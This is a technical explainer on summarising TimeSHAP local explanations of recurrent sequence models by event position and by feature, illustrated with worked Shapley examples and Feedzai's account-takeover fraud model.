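# Summarising local explanations of sequence models by event position and by feature for model review

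## What does an explanation of a single sequence contain?

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes an ordered list of events and returns a score. Banks use such models to look for fraud in an account's history, and hospitals, factories and energy companies also use them. Few people can tell from a model's internals why it gave a particular score, so data scientists and auditors use local explanations, which divide one score among the inputs behind it. To learn how the model behaves in general, a reviewer can compute local explanations for many sequences and summarise them by the position of each event in its sequence and by feature, or variable. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) describe this practice in *TimeSHAP*. At the fraud-detection company Feedzai, they used it on a model that looks for account takeover, a crime in which someone gains access to a victim's bank account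 and makes transfers from it. Their software is still available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for Python 3.10 to 3.14.

### An account as a matrix

The events in the Feedzai data are logins, transactions, and changes to the account's settings, such as a new password or device. Every event has a value for every feature, so a sequence is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per event. The event that the model is scoring has the index t = 0, the one before it t = -1, and so on. An invented account with three events and three features might look like this, with each feature's average over the training data in the last column.

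| Feature | t = -2 (settings change) | t = -1 (login) | t = 0 (transfer) | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, in euros | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Client age | 71 | 71 | 71 | 44 |
| Minutes since previous event | 4,000 | 3 | 2 | 600 |

The transfer is large, but the account looks stolen because of the order of events. Someone changed the settings, logged in three minutes later and moved money two minutes after that. A recurrent model can pick up such a pattern because it processes events one at a time and after each one updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward from earlier events. The score at t = 0 depends on both the latest event and that hidden state. Kim and Park noted in *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) that recurrent designs such as the LSTM and the GRU are still widely used for sequential data.

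Explanation tools for tabular data are designed for inputs that fit in one row. An analyst who applies one to a recurrent model can freeze the hidden state and vary only the latest event, as an earlier study of deaths in intensive care did. The explanation then attributes the whole score to the features of the latest event, however much earlier events contributed. Treating the hidden state as one extra input helps a little, because earlier events then get a combined attribution, but this does not separate the effect of the settings change from that of the login. Bento and colleagues instead varied the whole sequence, so that the hidden state changes along with the events that feed it.

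### Shapley values, the baseline and the base score

The numbers in these explanations are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a model explanation, the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the score. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when an analyst switches that input on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the inputs one at a time.

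Most models cannot run with a value missing, so turning an input "off" has to mean replacing its value with an uninformative one. These replacement values are the baseline. Bento and colleagues use the training averages, which in the table above are an amount of 50, an age of 44 and a gap of 600 minutes at every event. The base score is the model's score when every input is at the baseline.

For example, a shorter sequence might contain only a settings change and a transfer, with a base score of 0.05. The score is 0.25 with only the transfer on, 0.15 with only the settings change on, and 0.65 with both on. The transfer adds 0.20 if it comes on first and 0.50 if it comes on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The settings change adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two attributions add up to 0.60, which is the score with both on minus the base score.

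That equality holds for any number of inputs. In any single order the score starts at the base score, with everything off, and ends at the real score, with everything on. The steps in between must add up to the difference, and averaging over orders leaves the total unchanged. For m inputs the full formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's score with the inputs in S on and all others off. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come on before i.

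*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a reason to prefer Shapley values. It shows that, among methods that write a score as a base value plus one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties. The base value and the numbers add up to the score, an input absent from the example being explained gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

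The analyst still has to choose a baseline, which could be zeros, a single typical case or an average over many cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices of this kind. The 0.35 for the transfer is its share of the difference between this account and an artificial average one, and it could well change with another baseline.

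Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because m inputs have 2^m combinations of on and off. Three events have eight combinations, and sixty have more than a billion billion. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimation method, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from which inputs are on. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The regression recovers Shapley values because of its weights, which are largest for combinations with nearly everything on or nearly everything off.

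### Switching off columns, rows and cells

TimeSHAP applies KernelSHAP to the matrix, and the analyst decides what counts as one input unit. X is the sequence, and B is a baseline matrix of the same shape, with the training averages in every column. The list z has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. D is the square matrix with z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

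To ask which events mattered, the method switches whole columns on and off:

X D + B (I − D)

Multiplying X by D on the right keeps the columns that are on, and the second term fills the others from B. When the event at t = -2, the settings change, is off, its column in the table becomes 50, 44 and 600, and the other two columns stay the same. KernelSHAP then returns one attribution per event. In one stolen account that Bento and colleagues examined, the transfer at t = 0 received only 0.001 of the 0.84 score, and nearly all of the rest went to the four events before it, which an explanation of the latest event alone could not have shown.

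To ask which features mattered, it switches whole rows:

D X + (I − D) B

Here D is on the left, so it acts on rows. Turning client age off changes its row to 44, 44, 44, which removes the client's real age from the whole sequence. This matters for features that never change within a sequence. Turning a column off removes the real age, 71, from only one event, so the input describes a client who is 44 at one event and 71 two minutes later. Because the other events still include the real age, the event calculation may give little sign of how much the score depends on it.

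Apart from this change of formula, the two calculations are the same. In both, the model's input is B when everything is off and X when everything is on. The event attributions and the feature attributions therefore each add up to the same total, the score minus the base score, and differ only in how they divide it.

The third choice is to switch single cells, which gives a separate attribution to, say, the amount at t = 0. The formula works cell by cell, taking the value from X where a cell is on and from B where it is off. The difficulty is the number of cells. Bento and colleagues illustrate their remedy on a hypothetical matrix of 10 features and 60 events, which has 600 cells. They first group the oldest 53 events into one unit, a step called pruning. Next they run the event and feature calculations and keep the two events and three features whose attributions exceed a threshold in absolute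 value. Each of the six cells where these cross becomes its own unit. The other cells of each selected event or feature form one unit, and the remaining unpruned cells form another. Including the pruned events, this gives 13 units instead of 600.

The scheme assumes that the most important cells lie where an important event meets an important feature, which Bento and colleagues present as a guess. If a cell matters a good deal but its event and feature both fall below the threshold, the scheme would merge it into a larger unit and not show its importance separately.

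### Why the cells do not add up to the events

The cells of a column do not generally add up to the attribution of the event, nor the cells of a row to that of the feature, so summing the results of one fine-grained calculation is not a reliable way to get either. A very small model is enough to show this.

Suppose a sequence has two events, at t = 0 and t = -1, and two features, a and b, which gives four cells. The model returns 1 if feature a at t = 0, feature b at t = 0, and feature a at t = -1 are all present, and 0 otherwise, so the base score is 0. The fourth cell, feature b at t = -1, has no effect.

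When the cells are switched on one at a time, the score stays at 0 until the last of the three necessary cells comes on, and that cell gets credit for the whole jump to 1. Each of the three comes last in a third of all orders, so its average credit is 1/3. Adding up the credit by event gives 2/3 to t = 0 and 1/3 to t = -1.

If we switch on whole events, the event at t = 0 comes on with both of its cells, and the score jumps when the second of the two events comes on. Each event is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. If we switch on whole features, feature a comes on at both events together. The score jumps only once both a and b are on, so each feature also gets 1/2, although the cells of feature a add up to 2/3.

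| Unit | Sum of its cells | Attribution as a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Event t = 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Event t = -1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Feature a | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Feature b | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both columns of the table are correct. When cells turn on separately, t = 0 holds two of the three cells that might complete the set, and it gets credit for both. When t = 0 turns on as a block, it is one of two required inputs.

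Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the Shapley value of a group of inputs equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Their proof uses a version of the Shapley value that fills in missing inputs according to their distribution given the known ones. If missing inputs are instead set to a fixed baseline, correlations between groups do not matter and the additive form is enough. The two calculations also agree when interactions involve only two cells, because both split the effect in half if the cells belong to different groups. This is why the example needs three cells. But a recurrent model is useful largely because it can respond to combinations of events, and a model that reacts to a settings change, then a login, then a large transfer is not a sum of one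 function per event.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) make the same point about forecasting models in *TempShap*. Adding up a feature's cell values over time does not give the value of the feature as one unit, because the feature calculation only considers combinations in which all of that feature's cells are on or off together.

A reviewer also cannot work out the feature attributions from the event attributions, or the reverse. In the three-cell model, the two events get 1/2 each, and so do the two features. If the model instead requires only feature a at both t = 0 and t = -1, the events still get 1/2 each, but feature a gets 1 and feature b gets 0. If it requires only features a and b at t = 0, the features still get 1/2 each, but t = 0 gets 1 and t = -1 gets 0.

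Event attributions, and summaries based on them, therefore measure how much of the score depends on what happened at a given step, while feature attributions and their summaries measure how much depends on a given variable over the whole history. In *MotionBench-XAI*, a benchmark of Shapley explanations for data that vary over time, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) advise analysts to decide on the question first and then choose units that fit it. Kim and Park object to units that run along only one axis, because the evidence a model uses is often a group of variables that change together over some stretch of time. They instead use blocks of related features over an interval. The three-cell model partly supports their objection, since the four values of one half don't show that feature b matters at t = 0 but not at t = -1.

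### From one sequence to many

A local explanation, whichever units it uses, covers one score of one sequence, and the explanation for the next account may contain quite different numbers. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from a statistics group in Munich, describes the usual way to combine local explanations into a description of the whole model. The analyst explains every case, puts the results in a table with one row per case and one column per feature, and studies the columns, for instance by averaging the absolute values in each.

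Sequences need two such tables, since the event attributions and the feature attributions come from separate runs. One has a column for each position (t = 0, t = -1 and so on) and is used for the event-wise summary. The other has a column for each feature and is used for the feature-wise summary. An average in either table describes the sequences the analyst chose to explain as a group, and may not resemble the explanation of any one of them.

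## How are many local explanations turned into the two plots?

An analyst can build the event-wise and feature-wise summaries in seven steps.

1. Choose a set of n sequences.
2. In each sequence, choose one score to explain.
3. Align the sequences so that the event with this score is at t = 0, and discard any later events.
4. Compute the event attributions of each sequence and, in a separate run, its feature attributions.
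5. Put the event attributions in a table with one row per sequence and position, and the feature attributions in a table with one row per sequence and feature.
6. For every position and every feature, draw the distribution of the attributions and mark their mean.
7. Leave out features whose mean absolute attribution is below a cut-off.

Most of these steps involve a choice, and two analysts who choose differently can get quite different plots from the same model.

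### Choosing the sequences and the scores

Bento and colleagues explained every sequence in which their model raised an alarm, meaning it gave a score high enough to count as a prediction of fraud. If a sequence had several alarms, they explained the first. Their plots therefore show how the model arrives at alarms and leave out accounts that never triggered one.

Selecting only accounts that raised alarms makes the attributions larger on average, because the attributions for a high score add up to a larger total. It also tends to hide features that lower the score. If a familiar device often brings a suspicious account back below the threshold, those accounts are left out of the set and the feature looks weaker than it is. A random sample of all scores avoids this. Pega, a maker of business decision software, aggregates the explanations of a sample of model executions for its gradient boosting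 models. But in fraud detection, a random sample would consist mostly of uneventful accounts with low scores. A reviewer interested in both alarms and ordinary scores could draw a separate pair of plots for each.

Explaining only the first alarm on each account keeps an account with thirty alarms from being counted thirty times. It probably also favours recent events. Every earlier transaction on the account had stayed below the threshold, so something at t = 0 or shortly before it must have pushed the score over. The stolen account in the previous section, where the transaction at t = 0 received almost no attribution, shows how much the result can depend on which score is explained. Bento and colleagues concluded that the events up to t = -1 were already enough for the model to identify that account as compromised. If they had explained the transaction at t = -1 instead, it would have become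 t = 0, and the settings change four events back would have moved to t = -3.

Because positions count events rather than time, the event at t = -4 may be ten minutes old in one account and two months old in another, and both go into the same column. An analyst who cares about elapsed time could group the attributions by hours before t = 0 instead, but some groups might then have several events or none.

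The number of sequences to explain depends largely on how much computation is practical. Bento and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 combinations of "on" and "off" per explanation. With one event run and one feature run for each sequence, 1,000 sequences could need 64 million model evaluations, not counting the pruning step. Sampling fewer sequences reduces the computation but can miss rare patterns. If one sequence in 1,000 has a very large attribution at t = -15, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no such sequence.

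### Filling the two tables

Here are the event attributions of five invented sequences. A dash means that the sequence had no event at that position.

| Sequence | t = 0 | t = -1 | t = -2 | t = -3 | t = -4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | – | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | -0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.60 |
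| 5 | 0.70 | -0.10 | – | – | – | 0.60 |

This layout is easy to read, but plotting software often works better with the long layout described in step 5, where each row holds a sequence number, a position and an attribution. The long version of this table has 17 rows, with none for events that never happened. In the wide version, a program may fill the eight dashes with zeros or skip them, which leads to different averages.

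Unlike a dash, the 0 at t = -1 in sequence 1 means that the event took place but received no share of the score in the explanation.

Some models only accept sequences of equal length, so engineers pad the short ones with artificial events, often all zeros. An explanation that treats these as real events can give them attributions, because replacing a column of zeros with the training averages may well change the score. The analyst should check whether the table includes rows for these artificial events before interpreting the oldest positions.

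The feature table has no gaps, since every sequence has a value for every feature. It is useful to store each sequence's score and base score as well. The base score can differ between a sequence of 5 events and one of 200, because the baseline is as long as the sequence it replaces. The analyst can then check that a sequence's event attributions and its feature attributions each sum to its score minus its base score. A mismatch means that some values were lost before they reached the table.

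### Signed means and mean absolute attributions

Let φᵢ(u) be the attribution of unit u in sequence i, where u is a position or a feature. There are two common averages:

signed mean: M(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ(u)

mean absolute attribution: A(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢ(u)|

The signed mean measures how much u raised or lowered the score on average, compared with the baseline. Over all positions, or over all features, the signed means sum to the average score minus the average base score, because each sequence's attributions sum to its own score minus its base score.

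The mean absolute attribution is how far u moved the score on average, whether up or down. SLDS LMU use it to rank features by importance, and note that the ranking doesn't show the direction of effect. Mean absolute attributions also need not sum to the difference between the score and the base score. In the five sequences, those of the positions sum to 0.68 if absent events count as zero, but the score exceeds the base score by only 0.60.

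A(u) is never smaller than the absolute value of M(u), and it is larger only when u has both positive and negative attributions, which partly or fully cancel in M(u). At t = -1, for example, the five attributions are 0, 0.05, 0.10, -0.10 and -0.10, so their signed mean is -0.01 and their mean absolute attribution is 0.07. Bento and colleagues use both kinds of average. They report signed contributions, some of which are negative, but choose which features to plot by average absolute contribution.

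Taking absolute values at a different stage can produce a different quantity under the same name. *Feature Attribution (SHAP)*, the documentation of a software package for time-series models, describes an explainer that returns one value for every cell. The package uses this array to derive both a mean absolute value for each feature and a plot of importance by time step. Suppose a feature has cell values of 0.20 at t = 0 and -0.20 at t = -1. Adding over time and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking absolute values before adding gives 0.40. Either result may differ from TimeSHAP's attribution for the whole feature.

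### Sequences of unequal length

In a random sample of 1,000 of the Feedzai sequences with an alarm, the median length was 138.5 events and the longest sequence had 2,187. Fewer sequences reach positions further back. At each position, an analyst can average over only the sequences that reach it, or over all n sequences, counting absent events as zero. The results for the five invented sequences are as follows.

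| Position | Sequences with an event there | Mean over those sequences | Mean with absent events as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| t = -1 | 5 | -0.01 | -0.01 |
| t = -2 | 4 | 0.1125 | 0.09 |
| t = -3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| t = -4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Sum | | 1.0025 | 0.60 |

At t = -4, the two ways of averaging differ by a factor of five. Averaging over existing events makes that position look as important as the event being scored, although only one sequence reaches it. Counting absent events as zero gives 0.08, and only with this convention do the position means sum to 0.60, the total that the explanations had to divide among the events. If n(t) of the n sequences reach position t, the mean with zeros is n(t)/n times the mean over existing events, so an analyst who knows the counts can convert either into the other.

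Both conventions are reasonable. The mean over existing events estimates how much an event five places from the end contributes when there is one. The mean with zeros estimates how much that position contributes to the average score across the whole set. The second mean is smaller for old positions partly because few accounts have a long history, regardless of how much the model uses old events.

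Another weakness of the mean over existing events is that the group of sequences changes from one column to the next. In the table, the mean rises by 0.1225, from -0.01 at t = -1 to 0.1125 at t = -2. But sequence 5 has no event at t = -2, and the mean of the other four at t = -1 is 0.0125. Losing sequence 5 therefore accounts for 0.0225 of the rise, and the difference between the two positions within the same four sequences accounts for the other 0.10. This could matter a good deal in real data, since customers with long histories are likely to differ from new ones in other ways too. Printing n(t) under the horizontal axis makes the problem visible, and an analyst can also repeat the plot using only sequences that reach the oldest position shown.

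### Shares of the score

Reviewers often want to know what percentage of the score comes from the latest event. Bento and colleagues put it at 41% on average. There are at least two ways to compute such a figure. Suppose the event at t = 0 has attributions of 0.1 and 0.2 in two sequences, and the totals to be divided are 0.2 and 0.8, respectively.

The average share is the mean of 0.1/0.2 and 0.2/0.8, or of 50% and 25%, which is 37.5%.

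The ratio of averages is the mean attribution divided by the mean total, or 0.15/0.5, which is 30%.

The average share weights every sequence equally, while the ratio of averages weights each sequence in proportion to its total, so high-scoring sequences count for more. The two methods agree when all totals are equal, as in the five-sequence table, where both give t = 0 a share of 67%. Bento and colleagues do not state which they used. They give the average attribution at t = 0 as 0.28, so if the 41% is a ratio of averages, the average denominator was about 0.68. If it is an average share, those two numbers are not enough to work out the average denominator.

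Average shares become unstable when a total is small. If a sequence's score exceeds the base score by only 0.01, but its attribution at t = 0 is 0.10 and there are negative attributions elsewhere, its share at t = 0 is 1,000%. Adding one such sequence to a hundred that each have a share of 40% raises the average to almost 50%. Small totals are less likely when only sequences with alarms are chosen, but they could be common in a random sample of scores. The ratio of averages is much less sensitive to small totals.

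Negative attributions can produce percentages above 100% or below zero, even when totals are large. In sequence 5, t = 0 has 117% of the total and t = -1 has -17%. Some analysts prefer to divide each absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, which keeps every share between 0 and 100%. For the five sequences, with zeros for absent events, this gives t = 0 a share of 0.40/0.68, or 59%, instead of 67%. Analysts also need to state the denominator, because a share of the score differs from a share of the score minus the base score whenever the base score is not zero.

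### Pruned events and the TimeSHAP functions

Pruning long sequences raises a further problem, because TimeSHAP gives the oldest events a single shared attribution, provided that it is below a set tolerance. In the stolen account of the previous section, this group contained 277 of the 286 events. At Bento and colleagues' chosen tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence length in their sample fell from 138.5 units to 14, counting the group as one. So from about t = -13 backwards, roughly half or more of the sequences have no separate attributions, although most of them do have events there.

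An analyst can show the group's attribution in a separate column labelled "older events". This preserves the total without inventing values for individual events, and it shows the reviewer how much attribution the pruning grouped together. Leaving the group's attribution out is simpler, but the event attributions then no longer add up to the full total. Placing it at the most recent pruned position puts a value at t = -9 in one account and t = -40 in another, though each value describes dozens or hundreds of events. Spreading it evenly over the grouped events keeps the total right but invents a value for each of them. The group's attribution can exceed the pruning tolerance because the pruning test treats the recent events as one block, whereas the final calculation switches them on and off individually, which can change the group's Shapley value.

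In the package, separate functions do the computing and the drawing.

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `prune_all` | runs the pruning algorithm on many sequences |
| `pruning_statistics` | calculates statistics on the pruning for several tolerances |
| `event_explain_all` | computes event attributions for many sequences |
| `feat_explain_all` | computes feature attributions for many sequences |
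| `plot_global_event` | draws the event-wise summary |
| `plot_global_feat` | draws the feature-wise summary |
| `global_report` | computes the explanations and returns both plots |

The user supplies the sequences, a background instance as the baseline, and a function that runs the model. The function takes a three-dimensional array (sequences, events, features) and returns one score per sequence. Bento and colleagues strongly recommend that it also return the model's hidden state, because this makes the calculation much more efficient. The plots are made with Altair, a Python plotting library. Tutorial notebooks show the whole process on the public AReM dataset, with one model in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow.

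The latest version of the package by Bento and colleagues, 1.0.5, was released on 20 November 2026. Many users have not moved to it. In a recent quarter, version 1.0.4 accounted for 64% of downloads and version 1.0.5 for 23%, although these counts include automated downloads by testing systems. A review should record the version it used, especially because development has been uneven. As of March 2025, the code repository had last been changed in December 2023.

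The package's introductory page describes each plotting function in one line and omits how many positions the event plot shows by default, which average it marks, and where a pruned group's attribution goes. The code for the two plots is in `plot/event_level.py` and `plot/feature_level.py`. An analyst can also test the event plot quickly, because `plot_global_event` takes the table that `event_explain_all` produces. Plotting the five invented sequences from a table in the same format would show whether the mean at t = -4 is 0.40 or 0.08. Adding a sixth sequence with a pruned group would show where that group's attribution goes.

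### Drawing the distributions

Bento and colleagues' two plots show the density of the attributions, one by position and the other by feature. Some programs show density by dividing the attribution scale into bins and shading each bin by the number of sequences in it. Others draw a violin, a symmetrical shape that is wider where attributions are more common, or plot one dot per sequence and let the dots overlap.

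The look of a shaded plot depends heavily on the bins and the colour scale. In the tool documented in *Summary Shapley Explainer Demo*, from the software company H2O.ai, the user sets both the sample size and the number of bins. Wide bins can merge two groups of sequences, and very narrow ones can break a single group into stripes. A colour scale proportional to the count makes a bin with 3 sequences almost invisible beside one with 3,000. A logarithmic scale makes the smaller bin visible, but it also makes rare cases look more common than they are. If the software scales the colours separately for each position, a column with one sequence can look as dark as a column with a thousand.

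Violins are part of several toolkits, including the explanation package Shapash. The outline is usually a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bell curve on each attribution and adds up the curves:

f(x) = (1/(nh)) Σᵢ K((x − φᵢ)/h)

K is the bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A large h can hide the kind of split a reviewer is looking for. Suppose client age adds 0.10 to the score in half the accounts and subtracts 0.10 in the other half. With a normal curve, the violin has two clear bulges at a bandwidth of 0.03, but at 0.10 or more it has only one, centred on zero, where there are no accounts. Smoothing also spreads a pile of exact zeros to both sides, which suggests small positive and negative effects that aren't in the data, and it extends the tails beyond the largest and smallest attributions.

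Violins are particularly risky at old positions. At t = -4 in the invented data there is only one attribution, 0.40. Some programs draw no violin for it, while others, given a fixed bandwidth h, draw a smooth shape around 0.40 whose apparent spread depends entirely on the analyst's choice of h. Plotting programs also commonly give all violins the same area or width, which hides the fall in the number of sequences.

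Dots avoid smoothing, so a single unusual sequence remains visible, but they are prone to overplotting. If each dot has an opacity of a, then k dots in the same place have a combined opacity of 1 − (1 − a)^k. At an opacity of 10%, ten dots reach 65% and fifty reach 99.5%, so a spot with 5,000 sequences looks the same as a spot with 50. Readers then give too much weight to the scattered dots at the edges and too little to the dense middle. The plots in SLDS LMU's slides reduce the problem by jittering, or slightly shifting overlapping dots at right angles to the attribution axis, so every dot keeps its correct attribution.

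Those slides also colour each dot by the feature's value, so a reader can see that high temperatures go with more bicycle rentals. This is harder with sequences because a feature can change from event to event. Client age stays constant within a sequence, so its dots could be coloured this way, but the transfer amount takes a new value at each event, and its attribution covers all of them. The analyst would have to pick one value to colour by, such as the amount at t = 0 or the largest amount in the history, and the colours would show only that value. In the event plot, colouring by event type would probably be more useful, because it could distinguish logins from transfers at the same position.

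A plot can also show each sequence separately. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations*, give each sequence one row and each attribution one coloured pixel. The same row contains the raw data, the activations of one layer of the model, and histograms of all three. The display shows a hundred sequences by default. A clustering algorithm puts similar rows next to each other, and the result depends heavily on which data it clusters. For a network trained on FordA, a public time-series dataset, Schlegel and Keim saw patterns in both the attributions and the raw data when they sorted the rows by attribution, but the patterns in the attributions were faint or gone when they sorted by raw data. These are preliminary observations by the tool's designers, and the tool handles only series with a single feature. For event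 sequences, this layout would at least avoid the choice of denominator, since the rows for short histories would end sooner.

The marked mean and the distribution around it should treat absent events the same way, whatever the form of the plot. If the software draws only existing events but counts absent ones as zero in the mean, the plot for t = -4 has one dot at 0.40 and a mean at 0.08, which a reader could easily take for an error.

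### Leaving out small features

A model may have far more features than fit on a page. Bento and colleagues plotted only those with an average absolute contribution above 0.01. An example in the *Feature Attribution (SHAP)* documentation instead uses a fixed number, the top 20. A threshold applies the same standard across models as long as their scores have the same scale, whereas a fixed number always fills the page, even if the last few features hardly matter.

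Small features can matter in combination. Forty features with signed means of 0.008 each would all fall below a threshold of 0.01 if their attributions rarely changed sign, but together they would add 0.32 to the average score. A final row for "all other features" would show this combined effect and make the signed means in the plot add up to the right total. The row would sum these features' attributions within each sequence, then average the sums across sequences.

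The cut-off also removes features that have a large effect in very few sequences. A feature with an attribution of 0.50 in one sequence out of 100 and zero in the rest has a mean absolute attribution of 0.005, which is below the 0.01 cut-off. To keep such features, an analyst can include any feature whose largest single attribution exceeds a second threshold. The cut-off removes features with no effect too, and these can be informative. Bento and colleagues found two features with zero attribution in every sequence and traced this to each having a constant value in the raw data. A plot with the 0.01 cut-off would omit both, so the full feature table should accompany the plot.

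## What did the plots show about a bank's fraud model?

Bento and colleagues presented their work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020 and at the KDD conference in 2021. Their two plots describe a single fraud model of that period, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis because it used a bank's client records.

### The data and the model

The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% were logins, 20% transactions and 10% enrollments (settings changes). The model was a GRU, a type of recurrent network.

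On test data, the model had a recall of 79.9% at a false positive rate of 0.89%. In other words, it raised an alarm in about four out of five fraudulent cases and in just under one in a hundred legitimate ones. Because legitimate cases are so much more common, most of the alarms could still be false. If p is the proportion of cases that are fraudulent, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

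0.799p / [0.799p + 0.0089(1 − p)]

When one case in a thousand is fraudulent, only about 8% of alarms are correct, rising to 50% when about 1.1% of cases are fraudulent. The plots cover the first alarm in each sequence that had one, so unless account takeover was unusually common in this data, many of the accounts plotted probably belonged to honest clients using the bank normally. The plots show what leads the model to raise an alarm, which may differ from what distinguishes fraud. Separate plots for correct and false alarms would help, since a feature with much larger attributions in the false alarms would be a likely source of error.

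### What the event plot showed

The event at t = 0 had a mean attribution of 0.28. The four events before it had means between 0.03 and 0.13, and before t = -5 the means were near zero. The plot also had a tail of high values reaching back to about t = -20, so in some accounts a much older event had a large effect.

The latest event had the largest mean attribution, but the four events before it had about as much in total. Their means ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 and one was 0.06, so the four add up to between 0.25 and 0.35. A fraud analyst who looked only at the transaction that set off the alarm would often miss much of what produced the score.

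The means do not fall steadily with age. The mean at t = -1 is 0.06, lower than the values on either side. The event at t = -1 was often a login, which may explain the small attributions there. Both thieves and account owners normally log in before they move money, so a login just before a transaction does little to distinguish them.

However, the baseline could also produce this dip. About 70% of the events in the data were logins, so the average event is probably more similar to a login than to a transaction or an enrollment, at least in the features that differ between event types. Replacing a login with the average event should therefore change the score only slightly, even if the model makes good use of logins.

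An analyst could test the two explanations by splitting the attributions at t = -1 by event type and recalculating them with a different baseline, such as a typical transaction. If the logins still had small attributions, the first explanation would be more convincing.

### Does the latest event account for 41% of the score?

Bento and colleagues report that the latest event's share of the score averaged 41%. This figure is exact only if the base score is negligible, regardless of how they averaged the shares.

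If the 41% came from dividing the mean attribution to t = 0 by the mean score, the mean score would be about 0.68. With a base score of 0.01, the attributions would then add up to 0.67 on average, and the share of t = 0 would be 42%. With a base score of 0.10, they would add up to only 0.58, and the share would be 48%. If 0.68 was instead the difference between the mean score and a base score of 0.10, the mean score would be 0.78, and t = 0 would account for 36% of it.

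A very low base score is plausible, because a fraud model learns mostly from legitimate activity and should give an average-looking account a low score. But the baseline repeats the same average event at every position, which no real account does, so it is hard to predict how a recurrent network will score it. An analyst can easily check by running the model on the baseline at several sequence lengths and printing the result next to the percentage.

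### Would other methods have given the latest event 100%?

Bento and colleagues contrast the 41% with the 100% that other methods would give to the latest event. The 100% applies to methods that vary only the current input. Bento and colleagues cite an example from a study of deaths in intensive care, *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019).

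The 100% does not hold for explainers in general. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) had already extended layer-wise relevance propagation to recurrent networks such as LSTMs and GRUs. This technique works backwards from the model's output, layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it until all the relevance has reached the inputs. LSTMs and GRUs multiply some of their internal signals together, and the paper proposed a rule for dividing relevance at those points. It applied the technique to a model that reads a text word by word and predicts its sentiment, so the earlier words could receive relevance as well as the last one. *XNAP* (2020) uses the same technique to explain an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process from a list of events much like an account's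 history.

Relevance propagation needs access to the inside of the network. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed a method called FIT that does not. FIT measures how much of each shift in the model's prediction over time a given observation can explain. It compares the actual prediction with the one the model would make if given that observation but not the other new ones. If the two are close, the observation explains most of the shift. FIT scores observations throughout a series, and nothing in its design makes it assign all the importance to the last one.

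*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) compared ten general-purpose methods that give a value to every feature at every time step, including Integrated Gradients and a sampling estimate of Shapley values. The results for LSTMs were poor. Masking the inputs that a method ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy in much the same way as masking inputs by a random ranking.

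Feedzai could have used other methods that look beyond the latest event, but it would have had little assurance that they were accurate. TimeSHAP was not among the ten methods compared, so their poor results are not evidence that its 41% is right.

### An account far from the average

Sequence B, one of the individual accounts that Bento and colleagues examined, is the stolen account with 286 events and a score of 0.84. Its attributions look very different from the averages.

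| Event | Mean in the event plot | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| t = -4 | between 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.48 |

The event at t = -4 was an enrollment, and its attribution is 57% of the score, at least 3.7 times the mean for its position. An investigator who had seen only the event plot would probably start with the latest transaction and look for a problem with its amount or recipient. For this account, it would be better to start by asking who had changed the settings.

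Despite the 0.001, the transaction could well have been part of the theft. The earlier events were enough for a high score without it.

Sequence B may not appear in the event plot in this form. If the model also scored the transaction at t = -1, it had probably raised an alarm by then, and the plot would include that alarm instead. The plot may therefore contain few accounts like this one, partly because it covers only each account's first alarm. Reviewers who want to know how the model behaves after a theft has begun would need to explain later alarms as well.

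### What the feature plot showed

The feature plot divides the same scores by variable.

| Feature | Mean attribution |
|---|---|
| Transaction type | 0.29 |
| Event type | 0.092 |
| Client age | 0.090 |
| Features of the IP address and location | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Some features of the account | below zero |
| Two features that were constant in the data | 0 |

Transaction type has by far the largest mean, at 0.29, which is close to the 0.28 for the event at t = 0. The model may mostly react to the type of the latest transaction, but the plots can't confirm this, because the 0.29 could equally come from a series of transactions over the last five events. Cell attributions for a sample of the accounts would show how much of the 0.29 belongs to t = 0.

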